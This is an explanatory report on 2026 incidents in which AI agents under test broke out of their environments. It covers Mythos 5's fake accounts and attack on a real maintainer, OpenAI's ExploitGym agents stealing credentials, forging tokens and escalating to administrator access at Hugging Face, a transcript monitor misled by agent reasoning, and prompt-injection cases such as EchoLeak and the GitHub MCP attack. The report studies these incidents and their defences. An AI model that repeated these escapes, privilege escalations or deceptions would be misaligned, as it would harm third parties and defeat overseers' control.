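Mythos 5 spent most of its run in Anthropic's test getting past those checks. It chose the package by about action 70 and published it around action 1,400. In between, it tried many email providers, hunted for a phone number that one of them required, and looked for money to pay for the number. It finally found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Anthropic remarks that a human participant who had to go to these lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. A person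 might also have given up, but software can keep trying for a day, so checks that only delay it are a weak defence.

The publisher's PyPI account looked like that of any new user with a working email address. Nothing in such an account identifies the user as an AI agent, or Anthropic as the company running it. A token that names both the agent and its principal cannot help when the agent makes up an identity itself. The false identities on GitHub also undermined code review, which gives some weight to other people's comments on a change, because the author used them to comment on its own change.

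Such accounts can also outlast the run that created them. One of AISI's agents left public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Opus 4.7 found users with names such as "ctf@example.com" in the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them behind. These names make a real site look like part of a capture-the-flag exercise, so one agent's intrusion may have helped mislead a later one.

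### Operational failure or bad conduct

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (alignment is whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). It had a reasonable case, since it had given the models false information and told them to attack. Security exercises also often include realistic details, so a realistic target does not prove that anything is wrong. And the incidents could not have happened if the network had been closed, as both companies intended.

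Anthropic had changed its position by the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The first is motivated reasoning, which the September assessment calls biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The second is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

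The AISI incident is good evidence that the false statement about the internet was not the whole explanation. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection, and Mythos 5 still described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

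Follow-up experiments at AISI strengthen the case against the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run just before the malicious submission, using simulated tools so nobody could be harmed. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relies on in a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would hurt someone. With all 16, it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they tested showed some gap between their answers and their actions, though for some models the size of the gap depended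 on the wording of the question.

The choice of model also mattered a great deal, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it explained little of the harm in their rebuilt incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the challenge, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages are not forecasts. The models were also correct when they said that this environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour in such cases as evidence of misalignment, because models also say that real environments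 are simulated.

Anthropic looked for a cause in the training of Mythos 5 and found no single one, but it concluded that it was wrong to drop some training tasks that reward a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle. It had worried that the tasks made the model lazy, and its employees preferred the version trained without them. Anthropic also penalized that version during training for asking unnecessary questions. Such a penalty may make an agent more pleasant to work with, but it could also discourage the agent from asking the question that would have exposed the error.

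Anthropic's first explanation is therefore right about the cause of the exposure, and the open network is still the first thing to fix. But the explanation does not cover how the models behaved once they were online, when some stopped far more readily than others in the same situation.

Most of this evidence comes from the two organisations whose tests went wrong. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate with access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. METR had published no findings from this investigation by early December. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate and more limited, and is based only on Anthropic's own document.

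### How an agent can misread its feedback

Bayes' rule shows how an agent can see a great deal of evidence and learn nothing from it. The odds that a target is real, after a new observation E, are

odds(real | E) = odds(real) × Pr(E | real) / Pr(E | simulated).

Suppose the agent starts with a 5% chance that the target is real, or odds of 1 to 19. Mythos 5 gave this figure when Anthropic questioned it shortly after it had decided on the package. If the agent then makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds rise to 2¹⁰/19, about 54 to 1, and the probability to 98%. But if the agent assumes that a good simulation would look exactly the same, it treats every observation as equally likely in both cases, and the probability stays at 5% however much it sees.

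The assumption is fair for a realistic web page, but much less so for a working payment system or for 15 unknown machines that install a package, because few exercise designers would build those. When the researchers pointed to its 5% estimate and asked why it was going ahead, Mythos 5 lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to this, since many training environments are simulations and models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure.

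Attacking would have been reckless even if the agent's probability estimate had been right. At a 5% chance that the target is real, one such attack in 20 would hit real people, and the agent would gain only a solved exercise. An agent that took its own estimate seriously would have stopped to ask. Anthropic therefore treats recklessness as a separate fault from biased reasoning. This also explains why better evidence changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did.

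The timing of the feedback also matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns in between. This may partly explain why AISI's 16 additions had so little effect, since they were in a summary of earlier work and the agent then had up to 50 turns to continue. However, the two experiments used different incidents, so the comparison is loose.

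An agent's mistaken view of its environment can also mislead the system that checks it. Anthropic uses a model to review transcripts after the fact, and found that it would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the monitor was given only inputs, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

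Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim turns out to be false, the agent has to decide what that implies, and these agents chose to continue. An instruction still applies even if the agent discovers that it has internet access. For its own tests, Anthropic has added a classifier that looks for attempts to leave the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protection doesn't depend on the agent interpreting its situation correctly, but the classifier must still recognise the attempt.

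## The credentials OpenAI's agents used to enter Hugging Face

The OpenAI disclosure that prompted Anthropic's search, published on 21 July 2026, concerned a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents taking the test should have had no internet access, but they got online, guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and broke into its production systems to look for them. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks in the company's internal runs. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198.

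Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, 44% of them on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets, and went from one worker to administrator access in under 13 hours. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. About 700 agents coordinated although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

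Hugging Face published its timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. Delinea, a company that sells access-control software, retells it as twelve steps in *Every credential was a read* (2026). In ten of them the agent read a credential or used one it had read, and in the other two it made new tokens from credentials it already had. Delinea's conclusion that the agent never had to defeat an authentication control may be true of Hugging Face's systems, but it is not true of OpenAI's, where the incident began.

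### One credential for many agents

OpenAI ran a package server inside the test environment so that agents could install software without contacting the internet. The server was a copy of JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI gave many of its training and test runs the same credential for the server, so it could not tell from the credential which run had made a request.

The credential was meant for fetching packages, but it also let agents leave files on the server. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI says the agents could do this with the credential they already had, without exploiting a vulnerability. In late June, agents turned the shared credential into an administrator's by exploiting a flaw in how the server renewed tokens. One agent then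 created a permanent account for itself.

A separate credential for each run, limited to reading packages, would have kept agents from posting notes this way and shown which run made each request. It might not have stopped them from becoming administrators. OpenAI calls the June flaw a "reader-to-admin exploit", which suggests that any valid credential would have been enough to exploit it.

OpenAI staff had a chance to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and its message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents could still write to the server, however, and by the next day they were online again and had restarted the message board,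 this time by writing messages in folder names. The rebuilt server also issued anonymous access tokens that lasted a year.

### Tokens that users had left online

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the company's site. It checked that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the tokens to the message board. The agents could then act as 14 customers who had nothing to do with the test and publish datasets under their names.

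The agents could not have published with a read-only or expired token. Hugging Face could also have scanned public datasets for its own tokens and revoked any it found. But these measures might only have delayed the agents, because an ordinary new user can publish a dataset, and Anthropic's test of Mythos 5 had shown that an agent can open its own accounts. Delinea describes the attack as starting without any credential, which is correct for Hugging Face's internal systems but leaves out the user tokens.

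The message board made each stolen credential more dangerous. The credentials were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, so an agent that posted one gave every reader all the access the token allowed, without the limits and records that delegation would provide. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a Hugging Face production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

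The agents also found a leaked credential for a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. From 9 to 13 July, they used the account to store files and other stolen credentials. The account later helped identify the agents.

### From one worker to administrator

On 11 July, an agent used its access to publish a malicious dataset. The worker that processed it returned its settings, including keys for cloud services and the password to an internal database. From then on, the agents could act both as Hugging Face's customers and as its software.

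The database password had no expiry date and gave an agent read access to operational data. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had changed anything or copied data in bulk. A password that expired within minutes would have left less time to use it. Tailscale, which makes Hugging Face's private network software, suggests that workers should not hold such credentials at all. A separate program, called a proxy, can add the credential to each request. An agent in control of the worker could still send requests through the proxy, but it could not post the password to a message board.

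The workers run on Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over a group of machines. The group is called a cluster, and each machine is a node. From inside a worker, agents could get the node's temporary credential from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives machines information about themselves. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent that used this credential could read information about that node and its worker, but was denied wider listings and the stored secrets.

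Direct requests with the node's credential had failed, but the research model got around this limit by using the node's identity to request new, more powerful tokens for the software that manages storage. These lasted 24 hours and let their holder create programs anywhere in the cluster, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*. The model created a program with access to the machine's entire disk, took control of the node and spread to eleven nodes. A storage role that could not create programs would have blocked this route, as would a rule preventing workers from reaching the metadata service.

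With control of the node and the new tokens, the agent read the cluster's stored secrets. A single entry held 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote in its timeline, which Delinea quotes, that "everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it".

One of the 136 was the credential for a connector, an internal service through which Hugging Face manages access to its clusters. The clusters shared this credential, and Hugging Face had mistakenly put the connector's account in the group of unrestricted administrators. The agent gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second, then reached most of the other clusters where the account had the same rights. OpenAI describes more limited access, saying that the agent listed about 54 destinations and obtained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster. The descriptions probably differ partly because Hugging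 Face describes what the credential allowed, while OpenAI describes what the agents did with it.

A separate credential for each cluster, without administrator rights, would have confined the damage largely to the cluster the agent had already entered. Suppose that ten clusters each hold a copy of a connector credential, and each copy leaks with a chance of 1%, independently of the others. If the credentials are different, the expected number of clusters exposed is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If they are the same, any leak exposes all ten, and the expected number is

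10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.96,

nearly ten times as many. The advantage disappears if somebody stores all ten different credentials in one place, as Hugging Face did with its 136 keys, because a thief can then take them together.

The 13-hour figure fits Hugging Face's timeline. According to Delinea's account of it, an agent read a worker's token at 10:10 UTC on 11 July and used the connector at 22:43, about twelve and a half hours later. The first command OpenAI can confirm on a worker was at 16:07, so the agents may have been faster.

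### The stolen signing keys

The secrets also included a signing key, which is worse to lose than a token. When a service issues a signed token, it writes down who the holder is, what the holder may do and when the token expires, and then uses a private key to compute a signature for that text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without contacting the issuer. A service that also keeps a list R of revoked tokens accepts a token with text m and signature s if

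Verify(public key, m, s) = true and m ∉ R.

If a thief steals one token, a pair (m, s), the company can add m to its list of revoked tokens or wait for the token to expire. A thief who has the private key can write a new text with another user's name, wider access or a later expiry date, and sign it validly. The issuer doesn't know this new token exists, so it isn't on the list, and revoking old tokens doesn't stop it. The company has to replace the key, which also invalidates every genuine token signed with the old one.

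On 13 July, agents stole the signing key of OpenAI's own package server and made themselves an administrator token. Six days later, agents in a separate run, using a different unreleased model, found the key material that the earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone could read. They made a new administrator token, which the server accepted. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running on the server because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted. On the same day, agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store.

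Accounts differ on how the agents used Hugging Face's key. According to Delinea, investigators saw forged tokens used only to read the agent's own private datasets. OpenAI's later report describes an agent using a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. OpenAI had records from the agents' side, so its account is probably more complete.

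Delinea proposes keeping the signing key in a protected service. A program would send the service the text of a token and receive the signature, without ever holding the key. An agent that took over the program could still request signatures, but only until the company shut it out. The service could also refuse unusual requests, and it would keep a record of every token it signed so that the company could revoke them.

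### Limits on where a credential works

A company can also restrict where a credential works. Hugging Face protected its code repositories with such network limits, so the stolen repository credential was not enough to reach everything. But the 136 keys also included one for Hugging Face's private network (its VPN) that could register new devices. On the evening of 12 July, agents used it to add an outside machine they controlled. Within two hours, they had downloaded Hugging Face's source code through the private network, from four private repositories by OpenAI's count.

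The network limit therefore stopped the agents only until they had a credential to join the network. Tailscale reports that they registered 181 machines with one reusable key, which Hugging Face had created for automated testing. A single-use key would have let them register only one machine, but one was enough to reach the repositories. Tailscale argues that the long-lived key was unnecessary and recommends workload identity, which requires each machine to prove what it is. NIST's proposal draws on the same standards. With workload identity, an agent in control of a genuine testing machine could still join the network as that machine, but it could not transfer that permission to a machine elsewhere.

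Tailscale can tie a device's network key to one machine by storing it in a security chip that prevents copying, though the company turned this off by default on Linux and Windows after trouble with some users' hardware. This protection would not have helped here, because the agents could register new devices instead of copying an existing device's identity.

Where Hugging Face had no such limit, the agents' location made no difference. Delinea notes that the requests came from unusual places but that nothing along the path checked their origin. The services received valid credentials in the expected form and accepted them.

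The agents did far less damage than an attacker intent on harm could have done with the same credentials. Hugging Face confirmed access to five datasets of test solutions, and its checks found its published software clean. One agent changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which set off an automated test run, but nobody merged it. The agents' own behaviour helped limit the damage. According to Delinea, every destructive command they sent to the cloud provider was in a trial mode that makes no changes. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

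### Matching the two investigations

The agents appeared in Hugging Face's logs as customers and as the company's own services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but says the company did not know which model the system used.

Shared credentials make attribution even harder, because a correct record of a credential's use could still match many users. Delinea points out that when every cluster depends on one credential, nobody can tell which cluster used it. The same applies to the runs that shared a credential for OpenAI's package server. The staff on call in June traced the activity to ExploitGym, but they needed evidence other than the credential.

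Hugging Face also had trouble identifying the stolen credentials. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. Investigators found the rest after reconstructing the encoding. Revoking only the credentials found in the plain search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests around OpenAI's package server. Investigators traced the requests to the Organization 1 account and found Hugging Face credentials among the files there. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its own incident. OpenAI then realised the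 two incidents were the same, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Finding the same long random credential in two investigations is good evidence that the incidents are connected, since a chance match is very unlikely. The evidence is weaker if the credential was on a public website, where several attackers might have found it. Hugging Face's logs provided two better matches, the address of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. The companies connected the incidents through things the agents had stolen or left behind. No credential in the chain identified an agent, its run, or OpenAI as the party responsible for it.

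### Changes to identity and access

Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also replaced the signing key, which made the forged tokens useless. Workers can no longer reach the metadata service, so an agent that takes over a worker cannot get the node's identity there. The clusters also now have stricter rules about which programs they will start, which blocks the route from worker to node at a second point.

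OpenAI had already taken the shared credential away from new runs in early July. On 20 July, it deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. It then removed the package server from that research environment altogether. Under its longer-term plan, OpenAI is

- restricting research systems to a short list of approved outside destinations,
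- preventing the programs on them from changing their own network limits,
- monitoring identity and access activity across all its research environments.

The plan focuses more on networks, isolation and monitoring than on how agents identify themselves. OpenAI says least privilege is as vital as ever. But if many runs shared a credential for another service, the new monitoring might catch misuse sooner without showing which run was responsible.

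OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and staff did receive the June alert but let the test continue. Under a new rule that addresses that failure more directly, OpenAI expects the people alerted to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

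### How often models reach outside a sandbox

In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models use credentials or files from outside a sandbox that testers have deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The percentages do not measure how much harm a model does outside the sandbox, or whether it could break out of a sound one.

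The improvement over Mythos 5 is large, but Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also disclosed that an outside partner had seen the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

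A low rate is also less reassuring when many agents run at once. If 3.1% of 700 agents used a credential from outside their sandbox, that would be about 22 agents. At OpenAI, a single agent only had to post the 14 user tokens once for the others to have them.

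## Assistants hijacked by the text they read

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to find or steal credentials. An outsider using prompt injection doesn't need to, because the targeted agent already has credentials and may use them to follow instructions planted in text it reads. This can happen even if neither the user nor the agent's developer does anything wrong.

### Instructions and data in one stream

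Suppose the travel agent searches the employee's mailbox for the conference dates and finds a stranger's message with instructions to forward the employee's invoices to an outside address. The harness adds this message to the same input that holds the developer's rules and the employee's request, and the model chooses its next step based on the whole input. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the input as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens", tokens being the small pieces of text that a model processes.

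Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train models to give the user's words priority over anything a tool returns. These measures make a model less likely to obey instructions that a stranger has put in an email, but they don't prevent it. With database software, a program can send a command and its data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. This is hard to copy for a language model because the same email may contain instructions the agent should follow. If a user says, "Do what the organisers ask," the agent has to take some of its instructions from the organisers' emails.

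*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agent hijacking as a new form of an old problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

### The confused deputy

The damage comes from combining this weakness with the agent's access. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the engineer Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, which rented out computer time in the 1970s. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive debugging output. According to Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler also had permission to write to any file in its own system directory, because it kept statistics there. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, as the output file. The compiler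 had permission to change that file, though the customer didn't, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. If the compiler had required a capability instead of a file name, a customer could not have supplied one for the billing file. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents too.

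Capabilities would help less with an agent than with the compiler. At Tymshare, the file name clearly came from the customer. When an agent asks to open a file, the request comes from a model that has read the employee's words and the stranger's together, and nothing in the request shows whose words prompted it. Capabilities can limit what the agent can reach, but within those limits it can still act for the wrong person.

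### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could use it to steal that information by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published the findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

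The attack starts when the outsider's email arrives in an employee's mailbox. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and it searches her mail and files. If the search returns the outsider's email, that text enters the model's input next to internal documents. The instructions planted in the email lead the model to put information from those documents into a web address in its answer. Her browser loads the address automatically, as it would for a picture, which sends the information to the outsider's server without her clicking on anything.

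According to Reddy and Gujral in *EchoLeak*, the attack got past both Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions and its filter for removing suspicious links. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products.

### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on most public ones. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that a malicious issue could make a developer's agent disclose private code and data.

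The developer in the demonstration had one public and one private repository, and used Anthropic's Claude Desktop with GitHub's MCP server, the software that connects agents to GitHub. When the developer asked the agent to look at the public repository's issues, it read the planted issue and opened the private repository. It then copied private information into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it.

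The attack did not require a bug in the MCP server. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the server works through the user's account, so it can reach everything the user can. The table below shows whose rights each step relied on.

| Step | EchoLeak | GitHub | Rights used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider plants text | Sends an email | Opens a public issue | Those of any stranger |
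| Agent reads it | Searches the mailbox | Reads the issues | The user's |
| Agent reads private data | Retrieves internal documents | Opens the private repository | The user's |
| Data gets out | Browser loads a web address | Agent writes to the public repository | None needed in EchoLeak, the user's on GitHub |

An ordinary permission check has no reason to refuse any of these steps. It decides from three things, which can be written as

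allow(identity, action, resource).

If the developer asks the agent to open the private repository, the values are the developer's account, "read" and that repository. They are the same if the planted issue leads the agent to open it, so the check has to give the same answer. Recording the agent's identity next to the developer's, as delegation does, would improve the log but would not show that an outsider was involved.

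A narrower credential would have stopped the attack on GitHub. With a token for the public repository only, the agent would still have followed the planted instructions, but GitHub would have refused the request. However, the developer could not then use the same session for work that involves both repositories. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers also said that careful developers could avoid the attack by approving each action, but suspected that many choose "always allow".

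In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to and from public repositories through its server, to keep passwords and keys from leaking. Such a scan would probably miss a customer list or an unannounced plan, because these lack the recognisable format that passwords and keys often have.

### The three-part rule

Both attacks needed an agent with three properties, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists as

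- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content,
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

His rule is that no agent should combine all three. If any one is missing, an outsider cannot reach the agent, finds nothing worth stealing, or cannot receive the stolen data. The rule's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can alter something in another system or communicate externally. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains that an agent that needs all three should work under supervision,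 for example with a person approving its actions.

Meta's rule forbids more than Willison's because it also covers changes of state. Willison's rule allows an assistant that sorts an employee's mail but cannot send anything, since no data can get out. But a hostile email could still make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, and the employee might miss the deadline. Meta's rule requires supervision for this assistant. Meta's own example, an "Email-Bot" that reads new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies, breaks both rules. It could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, losing access to the rest of the inbox, or writing drafts for a person to send, but each change would make it less useful.

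The rules can be hard to apply because outbound channels are not always obvious. In EchoLeak, Copilot needed only the ability to display an answer containing a web address, not a tool for sending messages. Counting by session also misses a risk if an agent keeps notes, since text it stores after reading an untrusted page may influence a later session that has access to private data.

Having only two of the properties does not make an agent safe either, although the diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels those combinations "Safe". An agent that reads hostile pages can still give its user a false answer, even if answering is all it can do. The rules also don't cover ordinary mistakes. PocketOS's agent could access and change a sensitive system, but as far as anyone knows it had read nothing hostile, so both rules would have allowed it to run.

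### How often attacks succeed

Tests in January 2025 by CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, show how much an agent's hijacking rate depends on the attacker. They used AgentDojo, which simulates workplaces, bank accounts and similar settings where an agent meets planted text while doing a legitimate task. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models of the time. The strongest existing attack hijacked it in 11% of cases. CAISI and Britain's AISI then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others, where the best one succeeded in 81% of cases. Both tests used the same model, so the 11% mainly reflected its resistance to known attacks.

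*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later and much larger test, a public competition held by the security company Gray Swan. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of text, such as an email or a web page, and had to make the agent do something harmful, usually without any sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

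Despite the 0.5% rate, attackers eventually beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) in the final results, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But they could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is rarely true of real outsiders, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Real attackers could spread an attack over several turns, which the competition did not allow.

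CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that robustness varied sharply between models and that more capable models were not consistently more robust. *INFUSE* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 41,824 attack runs on 19 models.

### Repeated and adaptive attacks

An attacker who fails can usually try again. In a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and 100 attempts in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be

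1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The measured 63% is far below 99%, which suggests that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed within a few attempts in others. If a company's agent survives a few attacks, that is some evidence that it will survive more of the same kind, but it is not evidence about a different kind of attack or about the same agent in a different setting.

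An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the model. In February 2026, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them. In May, attackers hijacked a browser agent running Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat.

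Anthropic's later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's browser agent running Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark.

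None of the attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is a strong result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, an agent would resist all 129 with probability (1 − p)¹²⁹. That probability is still 5% when p is about 2.3%, so the result is consistent with a success rate of up to roughly 2%. This estimate applies only to attacks as good as those tested.

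Attackers succeed much more often when they can adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 browser tasks, first with fixed text and then with an attacker who had up to 64 attempts and could revise the text after seeing how the agent responded. The success rate rose from 2.05% to 30.66% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and from 0.49% to 65.23% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Against the other five models, it reached 79% to 95%. A company choosing between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 based on the fixed attacks would have picked GPT-5.5, which did worse against the adaptive attacker.

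The same test measured how often the attacker could corrupt the agent's answer without changing anything else. Adaptive attacks did this to Sonnet 5 in 40.57% of tasks, compared with 7.90% when they had to change something in an application. An agent with no outbound channel and no power to change anything would still be exposed to attacks that corrupt its answers.

Google DeepMind's test in November 2026 used a stronger attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) assigned 16 attacking agents to each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and could make up to 320 attempts between them. To succeed, they had to make the target call a specific tool, unrelated to the user's task, with the right values. In one scenario, they had to make an agent that was booking a tutoring session record a blood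 pressure reading.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant of the seven models tested. When the attacking agents also ran on Argon, it held out against 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and against all 320 in 66%. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, held out in only 1% of scenarios.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. Argon resisted all 150 attempts in every scenario when any of three weaker Gemini models attacked it, so a test using only those attackers would have given it a perfect score. Attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition also succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Opus 5's result in the browser may reflect weak attacks too, though nobody has published a test of it against the stronger attacker.

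Kurakin and colleagues' figures probably overstate the danger to Google's customers, because the researchers turned off the defences that Google runs outside the model and chose harmless actions as targets. A model that would record a blood pressure reading for a stranger might refuse to send out a password. The researchers used harmless targets to separate a model's ability to ignore a stranger's instructions from its ability to recognise harm. However, an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps to do harm.

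### Training models to resist

Developers have good reasons to keep training models against injection. The training protects an agent in any job, including those that need all three of Willison's properties, and it can prevent false answers as well as stolen files. It has also made attacks less successful. In one email scenario, an adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, SecurityWeek reported. Google DeepMind (2025) said that such training did not significantly reduce performance on normal tasks. It said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive, and accepted that no model would be completely immune.

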